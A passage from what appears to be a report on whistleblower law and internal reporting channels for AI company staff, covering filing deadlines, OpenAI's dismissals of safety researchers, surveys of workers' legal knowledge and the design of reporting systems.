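Afterwards she should note any change in her duties, reviews, access or pay, and how the company treats colleagues in similar positions. Resigning in anger is a mistake, because she would usually have to prove that the company forced her out. She should also speak to her lawyer before signing a severance agreement or letting investigators look through her personal phone. California generally forbids employers from demanding an employee's private messages, but they can request those they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation.

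### Filing deadlines

Deadlines range from days to years. Legislators and courts can change them, so a worker should confirm the current one with the agency or a lawyer as soon as she suspects retaliation.

| Law | Where the worker files | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c), workplace safety | OSHA | 30 days |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | OSHA | 180 days after the retaliation, or after she learned of it |
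| National Labor Relations Act, Section 7 | Labor Board | 6 months, including serving the charge on the employer |
| Dodd-Frank | Federal court | Usually 6 years; if she discovers the facts late, 3 years from then, up to 10 years in total |
| False Claims Act | Federal court | 3 years |
| Federal contractor law (section 4712) | The agency's inspector general | 3 years |
| California section 1102.5 | State Labor Commissioner | 1 year |
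| California section 1102.5 | Court | 3 years for most remedies, 1 year for the civil penalty |
| SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Court | Not stated in the section; probably 3 years, but acting within 1 year is safer |
| California public policy exception | Court | 2 years |
| New York section 740 | Court | 2 years |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | National court or tribunal | Set by each country; in Germany, 3 weeks to challenge a dismissal |
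| Employment Rights Act 1996 (Great Britain) | Acas, the conciliation service, then an employment tribunal | 3 months less a day, or 6 months once the change described below applies |
| Interim relief in Great Britain | Employment tribunal | 7 days after the dismissal takes effect |
| Swiss employment law | Employer, then court | Written objection before the notice period ends; claim within 180 days after the job ends |

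In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 2025 extends the time limit for most tribunal claims from three months to six. The government had planned to introduce the change no earlier than October 2026. A worker should assume the three-month limit applies unless Acas or a lawyer confirms that the longer one is in force and covers her case. She must contact Acas before the limit expires, which pauses the time limit, but she can apply for interim relief without contacting Acas.

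Under US federal law, the time limit for filing a complaint usually starts when the employer tells the worker of its decision, even if she stays on the payroll for another month. An internal appeal does not normally pause it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

According to Common Dreams, the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and one of the newspaper's reporters then named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on the investigation and was seeking an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning open to human monitoring. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe.

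Much of the sequence is undisputed. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model revealed less of its reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that investigators found disappearing messages turned on in some of the Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

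OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company's research leaders alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

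Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to an outsider. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they also deny being the source of the story about Astra. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Korbak says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation. He also wrote on X that the company had given him no details of what he had done wrong and nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

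Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. A court might treat that as a change of explanation, which can be evidence of retaliation, but OpenAI could reply that it objected to something else she did.

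On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to Constantin, the deadline for answers is 13 November. The introduction to the California attorney general's complaint is about the Hugging Face attack and does not mention the firings.

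It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the House letter or whether any of the three has started a legal claim. The lack of news about a claim is weak evidence that there is none, because some complaints to agencies stay confidential. If OpenAI dismissed the three in California on 1 October, they would have until about 1 April 2027 to file with the Labor Board, until 1 October 2027 to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, and until 1 October 2029 to bring most court claims under section 1102.5.

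### Whether the law protects sharing with an outside evaluator

Suppose a researcher tells a private evaluator such as METR about a problem that would be protected if she reported it to the right recipient. Her protection would depend on the law:

- **California section 1102.5 and SB 53:** probably none, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor someone with authority over her. It is also not a fellow employee who can investigate.
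- **New York section 740:** probably none, because the evaluator is neither a supervisor nor a public body.
- **Sarbanes-Oxley:** possibly some at a listed company, because the Act covers reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. An evaluator hired to investigate might fit those words, but the report would have to concern fraud or a breach of securities rules. The federal AI whistleblower bill leaves room for a similar argument.
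- **Federal contractor law:** probably none, because the recipient inside the company must be a manager or another employee.
- **Dodd-Frank:** none for telling the evaluator alone, because she must have reported to the SEC.
- **False Claims Act:** possible, because it has no list of recipients. She would have to be taking lawful steps to stop fraud against the government.
- **Section 7:** possible if she and her colleagues want help with their working conditions, but not for sharing confidential test results.
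- **EU Whistleblower Directive:** clear protection if the company has appointed the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel. Otherwise, a private conversation with an evaluator is neither an internal report, a report to an authority nor a public disclosure.
- **British law:** the same protection as for telling her employer, if a company procedure authorises workers to raise concerns with the evaluator. Without one, she must normally meet the conditions for going to the press.

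Whether OpenAI authorised the conversations matters a great deal to the dispute, but less to a claim under California law. Employment in California is usually at will, so Korbak and Balesni would need to connect the firing to a protected act even if they proved they had followed every policy.

Their stronger argument may rest on the concerns they raised inside the company. Korbak had objected that METR would not get enough access, and all three had raised concerns about model designs that would be harder to monitor. Raising those concerns might be protected under section 1102.5 if the three reasonably suspected a breach of law, or under SB 53 if they were covered employees reporting a catastrophic danger. If they also showed that raising the concerns contributed to their firing, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway, and would have to explain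 the breach of trust it has so far declined to describe.

Companies could prevent some of these disputes by defining in advance what staff may share. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wants the public or a regulator to learn of a danger therefore can't rely on telling an evaluator. Before sharing anything, she should get written approval that specifies the information, the recipient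 and the messaging system.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before, dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner worked on controlling future superintelligent systems, and Izmailov had spent time on the same team. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

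*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises the version Aschenbrenner himself later gave. He wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and, after a major security incident, shared it with the board. The company reprimanded him for going to the board and then looked for a reason to fire him. It settled on a document he had shared outside the company, which he says contained nothing confidential. He also says OpenAI told him it would not have fired him without the memo.

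In both cases, OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers over their handling of information, while the researchers believed it was over their safety work. The cases differ mainly in the evidence. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the company directly linked his dismissal to his report, which is rare in retaliation cases. The three researchers dismissed in 2026 say they got no written explanation, so they would have to rely more on timing and on any inconsistencies in what OpenAI has said. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi suggests that the Aschenbrenner case may have made OpenAI more reluctant to give reasons, because explaining his dismissal made the company look worse.

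California law has also changed since 2024, when telling the board about weak security did not necessarily count as reporting a violation. Aschenbrenner might therefore have struggled to show that the law protected his memo, even with strong evidence of the company's motive. Someone who sent a similar memo today could be reporting a breach of SB 53 if the company had failed to follow the security commitments in its framework. The three-year limit on most court claims under section 1102.5 runs out for Aschenbrenner in April 2027.

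## How well workers know their rights, and how to measure it

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well AI researchers understand the laws that protect them. Surveys of AI staff have mostly asked whether they know their company's reporting policy and whether they trust it. Tests of other workers show that they tend to overestimate their legal protection against dismissal.

### What AI staff have told surveys

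AIWI has interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier AI companies. A large share of those interviewed did not know of or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system, according to *AI Companies*, AIWI's call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In a separate anonymous survey, one person wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken training on whistleblowing, which would give workers a good reason to avoid it.

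AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gave early figures from the anonymous survey in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

- 55 per cent of respondents worked at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know it existed or where to find it.
- The vast majority had received no training on it.
- More than 90 per cent knew of no organisation that supports whistleblowers.
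- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

The precision of these percentages depends on how many people answered. With 20 respondents, random variation alone would mean the true value of the 55 per cent figure could be anywhere from about 33 to 77 per cent. With 200, the range would be about 48 to 62 per cent.

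The figures are also old. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI was the only one of these companies that had published its policy when Koch spoke, and Anthropic was preparing to follow. Trust may have fallen since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that those firings expose the risks of self-policing.

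AIWI has also developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take a five-minute core survey and an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosure. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The listed topics don't include legal knowledge, so the report may not cover how well workers know their rights.

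Other surveys are less useful for measuring how well workers know their rights. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a study in which 82 per cent of AI workers reportedly kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations, but this doesn't show whether they knew their rights. "AI workers" can also mean people who use AI tools as well as people who build models. For example, IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* describes a September 2026 survey in which 83 per cent feared blame or dismissal over an AI-related mistake, but the respondents were knowledge workers and IT leaders in general.

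### Awareness, knowledge, trust and willingness

Surveys often treat four different things as one. A researcher can score well on any of them and badly on the others.

| What the survey measures | Example question | What a "yes" or a right answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness that a law exists | Have you heard of SB 53? | She may think it covers everyone at the company |
| Accurate knowledge | Does SB 53 protect a contractor who reports a lawful danger? | She may expect the company to ignore the law |
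| Trust | Would the attorney general act on your report? | She may be wrong about which reports the law protects |
| Willingness to report | Would you report a dangerous release? | She may act differently when her own job is at risk |

In November 2025 the law firm Outten & Golden, which represents employees, commissioned a survey of 1,051 employed US adults. According to its report *Trust @Work* (2026), 44 per cent were unaware of government programmes, such as the SEC's, that offer whistleblowers protection and financial rewards. Corporate Compliance Insights' *84% of Leaders Expect Effects From AI Regulation Over Next Year* (2026) reported this as "Most employees don't know about protections for whistleblowers". But 44 per cent is a minority, and the question measured only awareness of the programmes. Someone who has heard of the SEC's programme may still not know that Dodd-Frank doesn't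 protect employees who report only to their manager.

In the survey, 95 per cent of workers trusted their employer to take complaints of misconduct seriously, yet 33 per cent said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting problems. If everyone answered both questions, at least 28 per cent gave both answers. Workers aged 35 to 44 were more aware of the government programmes than average, at nearly 63 per cent, but they were no less likely to say fear would stop them, at 35 per cent.

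These figures are a weak guide to AI researchers, who may have far more equity to lose but can often find another job quickly. Outten & Golden earns money from whistleblower cases, so it benefits from alarming results, though it also published reassuring ones.

Some reasons for silence would remain even if workers knew the law better. In 2024, TIME reported that many AI lab staff who shared concerns for a government-commissioned report thought they would probably lose influence over later decisions if they went public. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries and found that fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were both common. All 30 reported anyway, so the cases can't show how often those worries keep others quiet.

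Workers' willingness to raise concerns can also change faster than their knowledge of their rights. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, The Irish Times reported that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development. The law had not changed that week, and there is no reason to think those workers had just learned more about it.

### What workers believe about dismissal

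The most detailed evidence on legal knowledge concerns at-will employment. In *Norms, learning, and law*, Kim (1999) found that workers in Missouri, New York and California consistently overestimated their rights, with a remarkably similar pattern in all three states.

For the Missouri survey, 337 people filled in a questionnaire in 1996 while waiting to file claims at unemployment offices in and around St. Louis. The questionnaire described several firings and asked whether each was lawful. Respondents were told to assume that no contract or discrimination was involved, and to answer according to what a court would decide, not what they would like it to decide.

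| Reason for the firing | Said it was unlawful | Missouri law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The employer personally disliked the worker | 89% | Lawful |
| The employer wanted to hire someone cheaper | 82% | Lawful |
| The worker told a supervisor about a colleague's theft | 79% | Lawful |
| The worker reported a fire-code violation to a government agency | 89% | Unlawful |
| The worker refused to take part in illegal billing | 87% | Unlawful |

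The two rows about reports matter most here. Most people gave the same answer to both, although the law protected only the report to the agency. AI researchers could make a similar mistake by assuming the law protects any responsible report. The correct answers depend on the state and the year. A Californian who reported a colleague's theft today would probably be protected, because a state appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that section 1102.5 covers reports of violations by fellow employees.

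The Missouri respondents were very different from the staff of a frontier AI company. Only 13 per cent had a college degree or any graduate education, and almost half had earned less than $15,000 a year in their last job. But Kim concluded that most demographic differences mattered much less than a widespread belief that firing someone without cause breaks the rules. Employers' usual practices encourage this belief, and workers mistake the informal rule for law. Estlund (2002), in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights?*, also concluded that employees do not appear to understand the at-will rule. A doctorate in machine learning may therefore do very little to help someone understand it, though the Missouri sample had too few highly educated people to be sure.

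If researchers do overestimate their rights, telling them the truth could make some of them less likely to raise concerns. A Californian who learns that her state's general whistleblower law doesn't protect a memo about a danger that breaks no law may decide not to send it. Learning this beforehand would still be better for her than finding out after she was fired, but anyone who runs a training course should expect this effect. The course could reduce it by teaching staff how to check whether the same facts also show a violation of the law.

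### What workers believe about contracts and acting together

Workers make a different mistake about contracts. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, by J.J. Prescott and Evan Starr, found that US workers who had signed non-competes tended to believe these clauses were enforceable even where they were not.

So workers seem to overestimate the law's protection against unfair dismissal and underestimate its protection against unfair contracts. A researcher who made both mistakes might tell her manager about a danger that breaks no law, wrongly thinking the company couldn't fire her for it, but not report a violation to the attorney general, wrongly thinking her NDA forbade it.

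Prescott and Starr's finding probably applies to AI companies better than the Missouri results do, because well-paid technical staff often sign non-competes. Understanding one's rights under an NDA takes more legal knowledge than under a non-compete, because courts enforce most of an NDA's terms and the researcher has to know the exceptions.

There is much less direct evidence about how well workers know their Section 7 rights. Most AI staff have no union, so they could easily assume that federal labour law does not cover them. The Roosevelt Institute (2020) reported that workers who regularly discuss workplace problems with colleagues understand their rights better, but that many workers, especially those with low incomes and less education, lack the time and space at work to do so. AI researchers usually have both, but secrecy between teams may limit what they discuss.

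*What Workers Want Depends*, a study of 121 day labourers, found that those who knew employment law were more likely to want changes at work. Knowing the law may have made them more ambitious, or discontent may have led them to look it up. Day labour is so different from AI research that the result can at most suggest what to study.

### Testing knowledge with true-or-false cases

The best way to measure how well workers know their rights is to describe a case and ask them whether the law protects the person in it, though they can get the answer right by guessing.

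Suppose 100 researchers judge one case and 62 get it right. Call the share who really know the answer *k*, and assume that everyone else guesses with a 50 per cent chance of being right. The share of correct answers is then *k* + 0.50 × (1 − *k*). Setting that equal to 0.62 gives:

*k* = (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.24

So only about 24 per cent knew the answer. With 100 respondents, the 62 per cent figure has a 95 per cent margin of about 9.5 points either way. Dividing by 0.50 doubles the margin to 19 points, so the share who knew the answer could be anywhere from about 5 to 43 per cent. Halving the width of that range would take 400 respondents.

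The formula fails if people are confidently wrong. In Missouri, only 8 per cent were right about the firing for personal dislike, which gives a corrected score of minus 84 per cent. A negative score like this is a sign of a shared misconception. The same misconception inflated the scores on other cases, because someone who thinks every unfair firing is illegal will be right about the fire-code report for the wrong reason. The average score over all eight cases was 51 per cent, which the formula would convert to corrected knowledge of 2 per cent, as if people had been guessing.

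Paired cases deal with this problem. Both cases in each pair below describe a California employee with no formal responsibility for risk, but they differ in one fact that matters legally.

| Law named in the question | Protected | Not protected |
|---|---|---|
| California's whistleblower statutes | She tells her manager that she reasonably believes the company has broken SB 53 | She tells her manager that a release endangers the public, knowing it breaks no rule |
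| Section 1102.5 | She reports a suspected violation to the state attorney general | She reports it only to a newspaper |
| Dodd-Frank | She writes to the SEC about suspected fraud on investors, then tells her manager, who fires her | She tells only her manager, who fires her |
| National Labor Relations Act | She and a colleague ask for more testing time because staff are working nights | She makes the same request, but she has the power to fire her colleagues |

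A respondent scores only if she gets both cases in a pair right, one protected and one not. Someone who always answers "protected" would get half the single cases right but none of the pairs. The chance of guessing both correctly is 25 per cent, so if 40 out of 100 people get a pair right, the figure corrected for guessing is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20 per cent, with a range of about 7 to 33 per cent. This correction assumes that nobody knows the answer to only one case in the pair.

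The questions have to name the law. In the third pair, for instance, section 1102.5 might protect the employee even though Dodd-Frank does not. An employment lawyer should check the answers shortly before the survey and leave out cases on which lawyers disagree, such as whether the federal contractor law covers a danger unrelated to the contract. Asking how sure people are of each answer also helps, because a researcher who knows she is unsure will probably see a lawyer, while one who is confident but wrong may not.

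### Who answers, and who is afraid to

The ranges above account only for random sampling error. They are valid only if the people who answered are like those who didn't, which is unlikely in a voluntary survey about whistleblowing.

Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers respond to a survey, and 110 of them (55 per cent) don't know the reporting policy. The true figure for the company could be anywhere from 11 per cent, if all 800 non-respondents know the policy, to 91 per cent, if none of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out. The Missouri survey left much less uncertainty because 337 of the 398 people approached agreed to take part. Even if all 61 who refused had known that an employer could lawfully replace someone with a cheaper worker, about 70 per cent of the 398 would still have been wrong.

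Koch's early results came from people who received links through AIWI's network and, later, people who answered a public call. People who respond to a whistleblowing group have probably thought about the subject more than most, so their colleagues may know even less. The respondents may also be unusually distrustful, because a bad experience is a common reason to contact such a group.

Fear of being identified makes this worse. AIWI says it doesn't track IP addresses, lets people skip any question (including which company they work for), and advises them to use a personal device and network. To keep outsiders from posing as staff, it asks trivial questions only insiders could answer and checks for contradictory responses. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. This inconsistency could deter worried researchers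 from taking part.

A knowledge test can ask about a fictional employee, so respondents don't have to admit anything, and fear affects who takes the test more than how they answer. Respondents need more protection when the questions are about their own conduct. One established method is randomised response. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means. If 65 per cent of 200 people say yes when asked whether they have ever held back a safety concern, the estimate is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 30 per cent. The coin toss makes this estimate less precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 17 to 43 per cent.

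Researchers should also avoid publishing results for very small groups. "One of three evaluators at this company distrusts the board" is nearly a name.

### Whether notices and training raise knowledge

No published study appears to have checked what staff learn from the notices SB 53 requires. Evidence from other settings suggests that a written statement alone corrects only some mistakes.

The Missouri survey happened to test whether reading an accurate statement of the law corrects people's mistakes about it. After asking about the firing to hire someone cheaper, it repeated the question, adding that the company's personnel manual reserved the right to discharge employees "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". The share who wrongly called the firing unlawful fell from 82 to 63 per cent. Of those who were wrong the first time, 74 per cent were still wrong after reading the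 manual's wording, which accurately described the law. Some may have thought that the law overrode the manual, as it reasonably might with many company documents. A notice from a government agency might therefore persuade more people than one from a company, though the survey didn't test that.

Prescott and Starr ran an experiment in which they told workers whether their non-competes were enforceable. The information changed what workers believed and what they said they would do. But workers who were told their clause was unenforceable still considered it when thinking about whether to take a new job. They may have worried about the cost of a lawsuit, even one they would win, or felt that they should keep their word. A notice that NDAs cannot block reports to regulators might similarly correct workers' beliefs without removing all of their fear.

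The largest attempt to inform US workers about Section 7 was a 2011 Labor Board rule that never took effect. It would have made most private employers post a notice of workers' rights, including the right to act together without a union. The Board argued that many workers did not know these rights, inferring this partly from low union membership and the number of immigrants and recent school-leavers in the workforce. Two appeals courts struck the rule down in 2013. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. NLRB*, the D.C. Circuit held that treating a failure to post the notice as an unfair labour practice conflicted with the Act's protection for employers' speech. In *Chamber of Commerce v. NLRB*, the Fourth Circuit held that Congress had not given the Board the power to make such a rule. The Board stopped defending the rule in January 2014.

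The rule failed for legal reasons, so its failure is not evidence that notices don't work. A separate executive order required federal contractors to post a similar notice from 2010, so someone could check whether notices work by giving the same test to staff at contractors and at comparable companies that had no such duty.

Training may teach workers their rights better than a poster does. The closest large body of evidence is on diversity training. *A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training Evaluation* (Bezrukova et al., 2016) combined 260 samples and found that gains in knowledge lasted, while changes in attitude faded. If whistleblower training works similarly, a course could give researchers lasting knowledge of which reports the law protects, but any increase in their trust in the company could fade.

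A company could test its training by giving it first to a randomly chosen half of its staff, then testing everyone on paired cases a few months later. With a single true-or-false case, it would need about 340 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 62 to 72 per cent correct. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, so most companies would have to use several pairs and compare average scores. They should also keep attendance lists from managers, or the staff who most need the training may not attend.

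## Designing a reporting channel inside an AI company

Researchers who know their rights may still keep quiet if the only person they can tell is the manager who approved the release they are worried about. A company can give them a separate reporting channel, which can go further than the law. For example, it can accept reports about dangers that break no law, from contractors as well as employees. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for some staff but lets the developers decide most of its design.

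A company's own promises are harder to enforce than a statute. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if its wording is binding and the employment contract doesn't override it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The 2024 version was three pages long (OpenAI, 2024), and the company replaced it in January 2026 with a 13-page version (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The terms listed for Anthropic in the table come from AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

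| Design choice | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns accepted | Breaches of law or company policy; other objections go to the team responsible for the decision | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Who may report | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees, agents, interns and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and evaluators |
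| Recipients | Managers, HR, lawyers or a hotline | The same, plus security investigators and the compliance team, which runs the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Conflicts of interest | No stated rule | The company checks for conflicts before assigning a misconduct report | Reports about the officer go to the president |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, through the hotline | Yes, with replies through the hotline | Yes, through software from an outside supplier |
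| Checks on the channel itself | None stated | None stated | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

### Which concerns to accept, and from whom

A channel that accepts only reports of violations is easier to run, because investigators can compare what happened with a written rule. But researchers then have to work out which rule applies before they can report, and they cannot report a danger that is lawful. A channel that accepts reports of any serious danger avoids both problems but will receive more reports that turn out to be disagreements about risk.

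OpenAI now accepts reports of both misconduct and AI safety concerns, but handles them differently. A misconduct report can lead to an investigation. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. Suppose a researcher reports that users could defeat a model's safeguards within days. The team could find that the right executives had read her test results and close the case without anyone deciding whether the safeguards work. This approach may suit ordinary disagreements, since compliance staff are poorly placed to overrule engineers, but a report of serious danger needs someone who can test the claim.

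It is also hard to tell misconduct from a safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its AI policies as misconduct, but lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, as a safety concern. A researcher rarely knows whether a breach was intentional, so the company should investigate when there is doubt.

Anthropic's published policy doesn't make clear whether staff can use its anonymous channel to report concerns about cyberattacks. Anthropic describes three channels for staff: an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP's thresholds currently cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Cyberattacks come under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with California's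 SB 53. Anthropic also has unpublished policies that may cover this.

Contractors should be able to report too, because they often test models and have weaker legal protection than employees. OpenAI's policy covers them but asks them to go to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A small testing firm that depends on OpenAI for business may not want to pass on criticism. OpenAI expressly protects former employees only in the EU. Including them everywhere would make sense, because someone who has resigned over a danger may otherwise take it straight to a newspaper.

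### Who receives reports, and their conflicts of interest

Company lawyers know which reports raise a legal problem, but their job is to protect the company. Transformer criticised OpenAI's 2024 arrangements because the legal team that received reports would also defend the company against them. AIWI adds that a company could claim attorney-client privilege over an investigation, which might keep useful records from a whistleblower who later sued. OpenAI has since given its compliance team the central role in handling reports, but AIWI found it unclear how independent that team is from executives and lawyers.

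Security investigators have a more serious conflict of interest. OpenAI lists them among the people who can receive misconduct reports, but its security staff also investigate leaks, and in September 2026 they asked three safety researchers to unlock their phones. A company should keep safety reports away from anyone running a leak investigation, because a report may show who has been discussing what.

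Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer probably understands its Responsible Scaling Policy better than anyone. But he also helps run the policy, so a report that the company has broken it may well concern a decision he made or could have stopped. In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Sending complaints about him to the president avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the president is also a senior executive.

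An outside ombudsman or an independent director would be better placed than an internal team to handle a complaint about the company's leadership, but would know less about the technical work. An ombudsman whom executives can replace at will is also not very independent. A reasonable compromise is for a compliance team with its own technical staff to receive most reports, and for any report about a senior executive to go automatically to an independent director.

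### Anonymity with a way to reply

An anonymous report is often too vague to investigate, so the company needs a way to ask questions. Hotline software can provide one by giving the reporter a case number and a password for a private mailbox. She can answer from a personal device without giving her name. She can also use the case number to prove that the report was hers.

OpenAI promises that it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify anyone, but a manager can still work out who made a report by asking around. The 2024 policy forbade staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters, and the 2026 version does not repeat that ban. Other companies that copy the newer policy should restore the ban.

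### When only six people knew

Suppose six people see a bad test result and one reports it anonymously. Even if the software hides her name, her manager has six suspects. With no other clue, he would give each a one-in-six chance, or about 17 per cent, of being the reporter. If she was the only one who objected to the result in a meeting, he might think her five times as likely as each of the others to have reported it, which raises her probability to 5 / (5 + 5), or 50 per cent.

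Details in a report can further narrow the group of people who might have written it. If 40 people saw the result and 25 attended the release meeting, but only three did both, a report that mentions both points to those three. The reporter can sometimes protect herself by leaving out one of the facts.

There are three main ways to enlarge the group:

- **Wider access.** If the company emails summaries of test results to all 60 safety staff, each has less than a 2 per cent chance of being the reporter, other things being equal. Giving 60 people permission to open a file does much less, because the access log may show that only six opened it. Managers involved in the dispute should not be able to see that log.
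- **Delay.** If 30 people will know the result by the end of the month, waiting raises the number of suspects from six to 30. This makes sense for a problem that can wait, but not for a release planned for Tuesday.
- **An intermediary.** An outside ombudsman can rewrite the report to remove the reporter's style, then ask the company for records of 12 evaluations instead of one. If a different six people knew about each, there are 72 suspects. The number falls if the same people worked on several evaluations, and it returns to six if the ombudsman has to ask about the particular test.

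The company must authorise any outside intermediary in advance, because a researcher who shares confidential information with an outsider may lose her protection. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This can help a researcher judge whether her concern is serious before she reports it.

None of this helps if the manager punishes everyone who might have reported. If he leaves all six off the next project, the reporter suffers even though nobody has identified her. A company that takes anonymous reports should therefore check how it later treats the whole group.

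### Response times and investigation

Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. AIWI counts these deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but they apply only to misconduct reports. If someone reports an AI safety concern, OpenAI promises only that the compliance team will tell her when its review is over, although SB 53 separately entitles covered employees to monthly updates.

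Deadlines should depend on how soon harm could happen, since even 30 days is too long if the company plans to release the model next week. Someone should read a report about an imminent release or an open security hole the same day and decide within a day or two whether to delay. For other reports, a company could adopt one of the stronger standards in a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, which calls for acknowledging a report within seven days, giving updates within 30 and providing an outcome within 90. When the institute asked companies about this in November 2025, OpenAI and xAI answered that their policies had no specific deadlines.

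Investigators should first preserve the evidence, since a system may overwrite its logs within days. They also need technical experts from outside the team under investigation. They need the power to begin without a manager's approval, because otherwise an executive could block an inquiry into her own decision. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that investigations needed management approval. By November it said the whistleblowing team could investigate independently, even if a report involved senior management.

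The reporter should get a written explanation of what investigators checked, what they found and who decided what to do. If she disagrees with the decision, she can point to any evidence they missed.

### Appeals to the board

OpenAI's compliance team can refer a safety concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found that the policy does not let a reporter who disagrees with the outcome appeal directly to the committee. The people who approved a release could therefore make the final decision on a complaint about it.

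Companies have some reason to limit appeals, because directors have little time, depend on executives for much of their information, and could not rehear every technical disagreement. A policy could allow an appeal only if the company missed a deadline, the investigator had a conflict of interest, the investigation ignored important evidence, or the alleged danger could cause death or serious injury. The committee hearing appeals would need its own technical adviser so that it did not have to rely on the executives whose decisions it was reviewing.

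### Protection from retaliation

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The exclusion is reasonable in principle, because a safety report should not excuse poor work. But a manager who wants to punish a reporter will often call the punishment performance management. To make this harder, a company could require someone outside the reporter's team to approve any dismissal, demotion or pay cut within a year of the report, after comparing the reporter with colleagues who had similar records.

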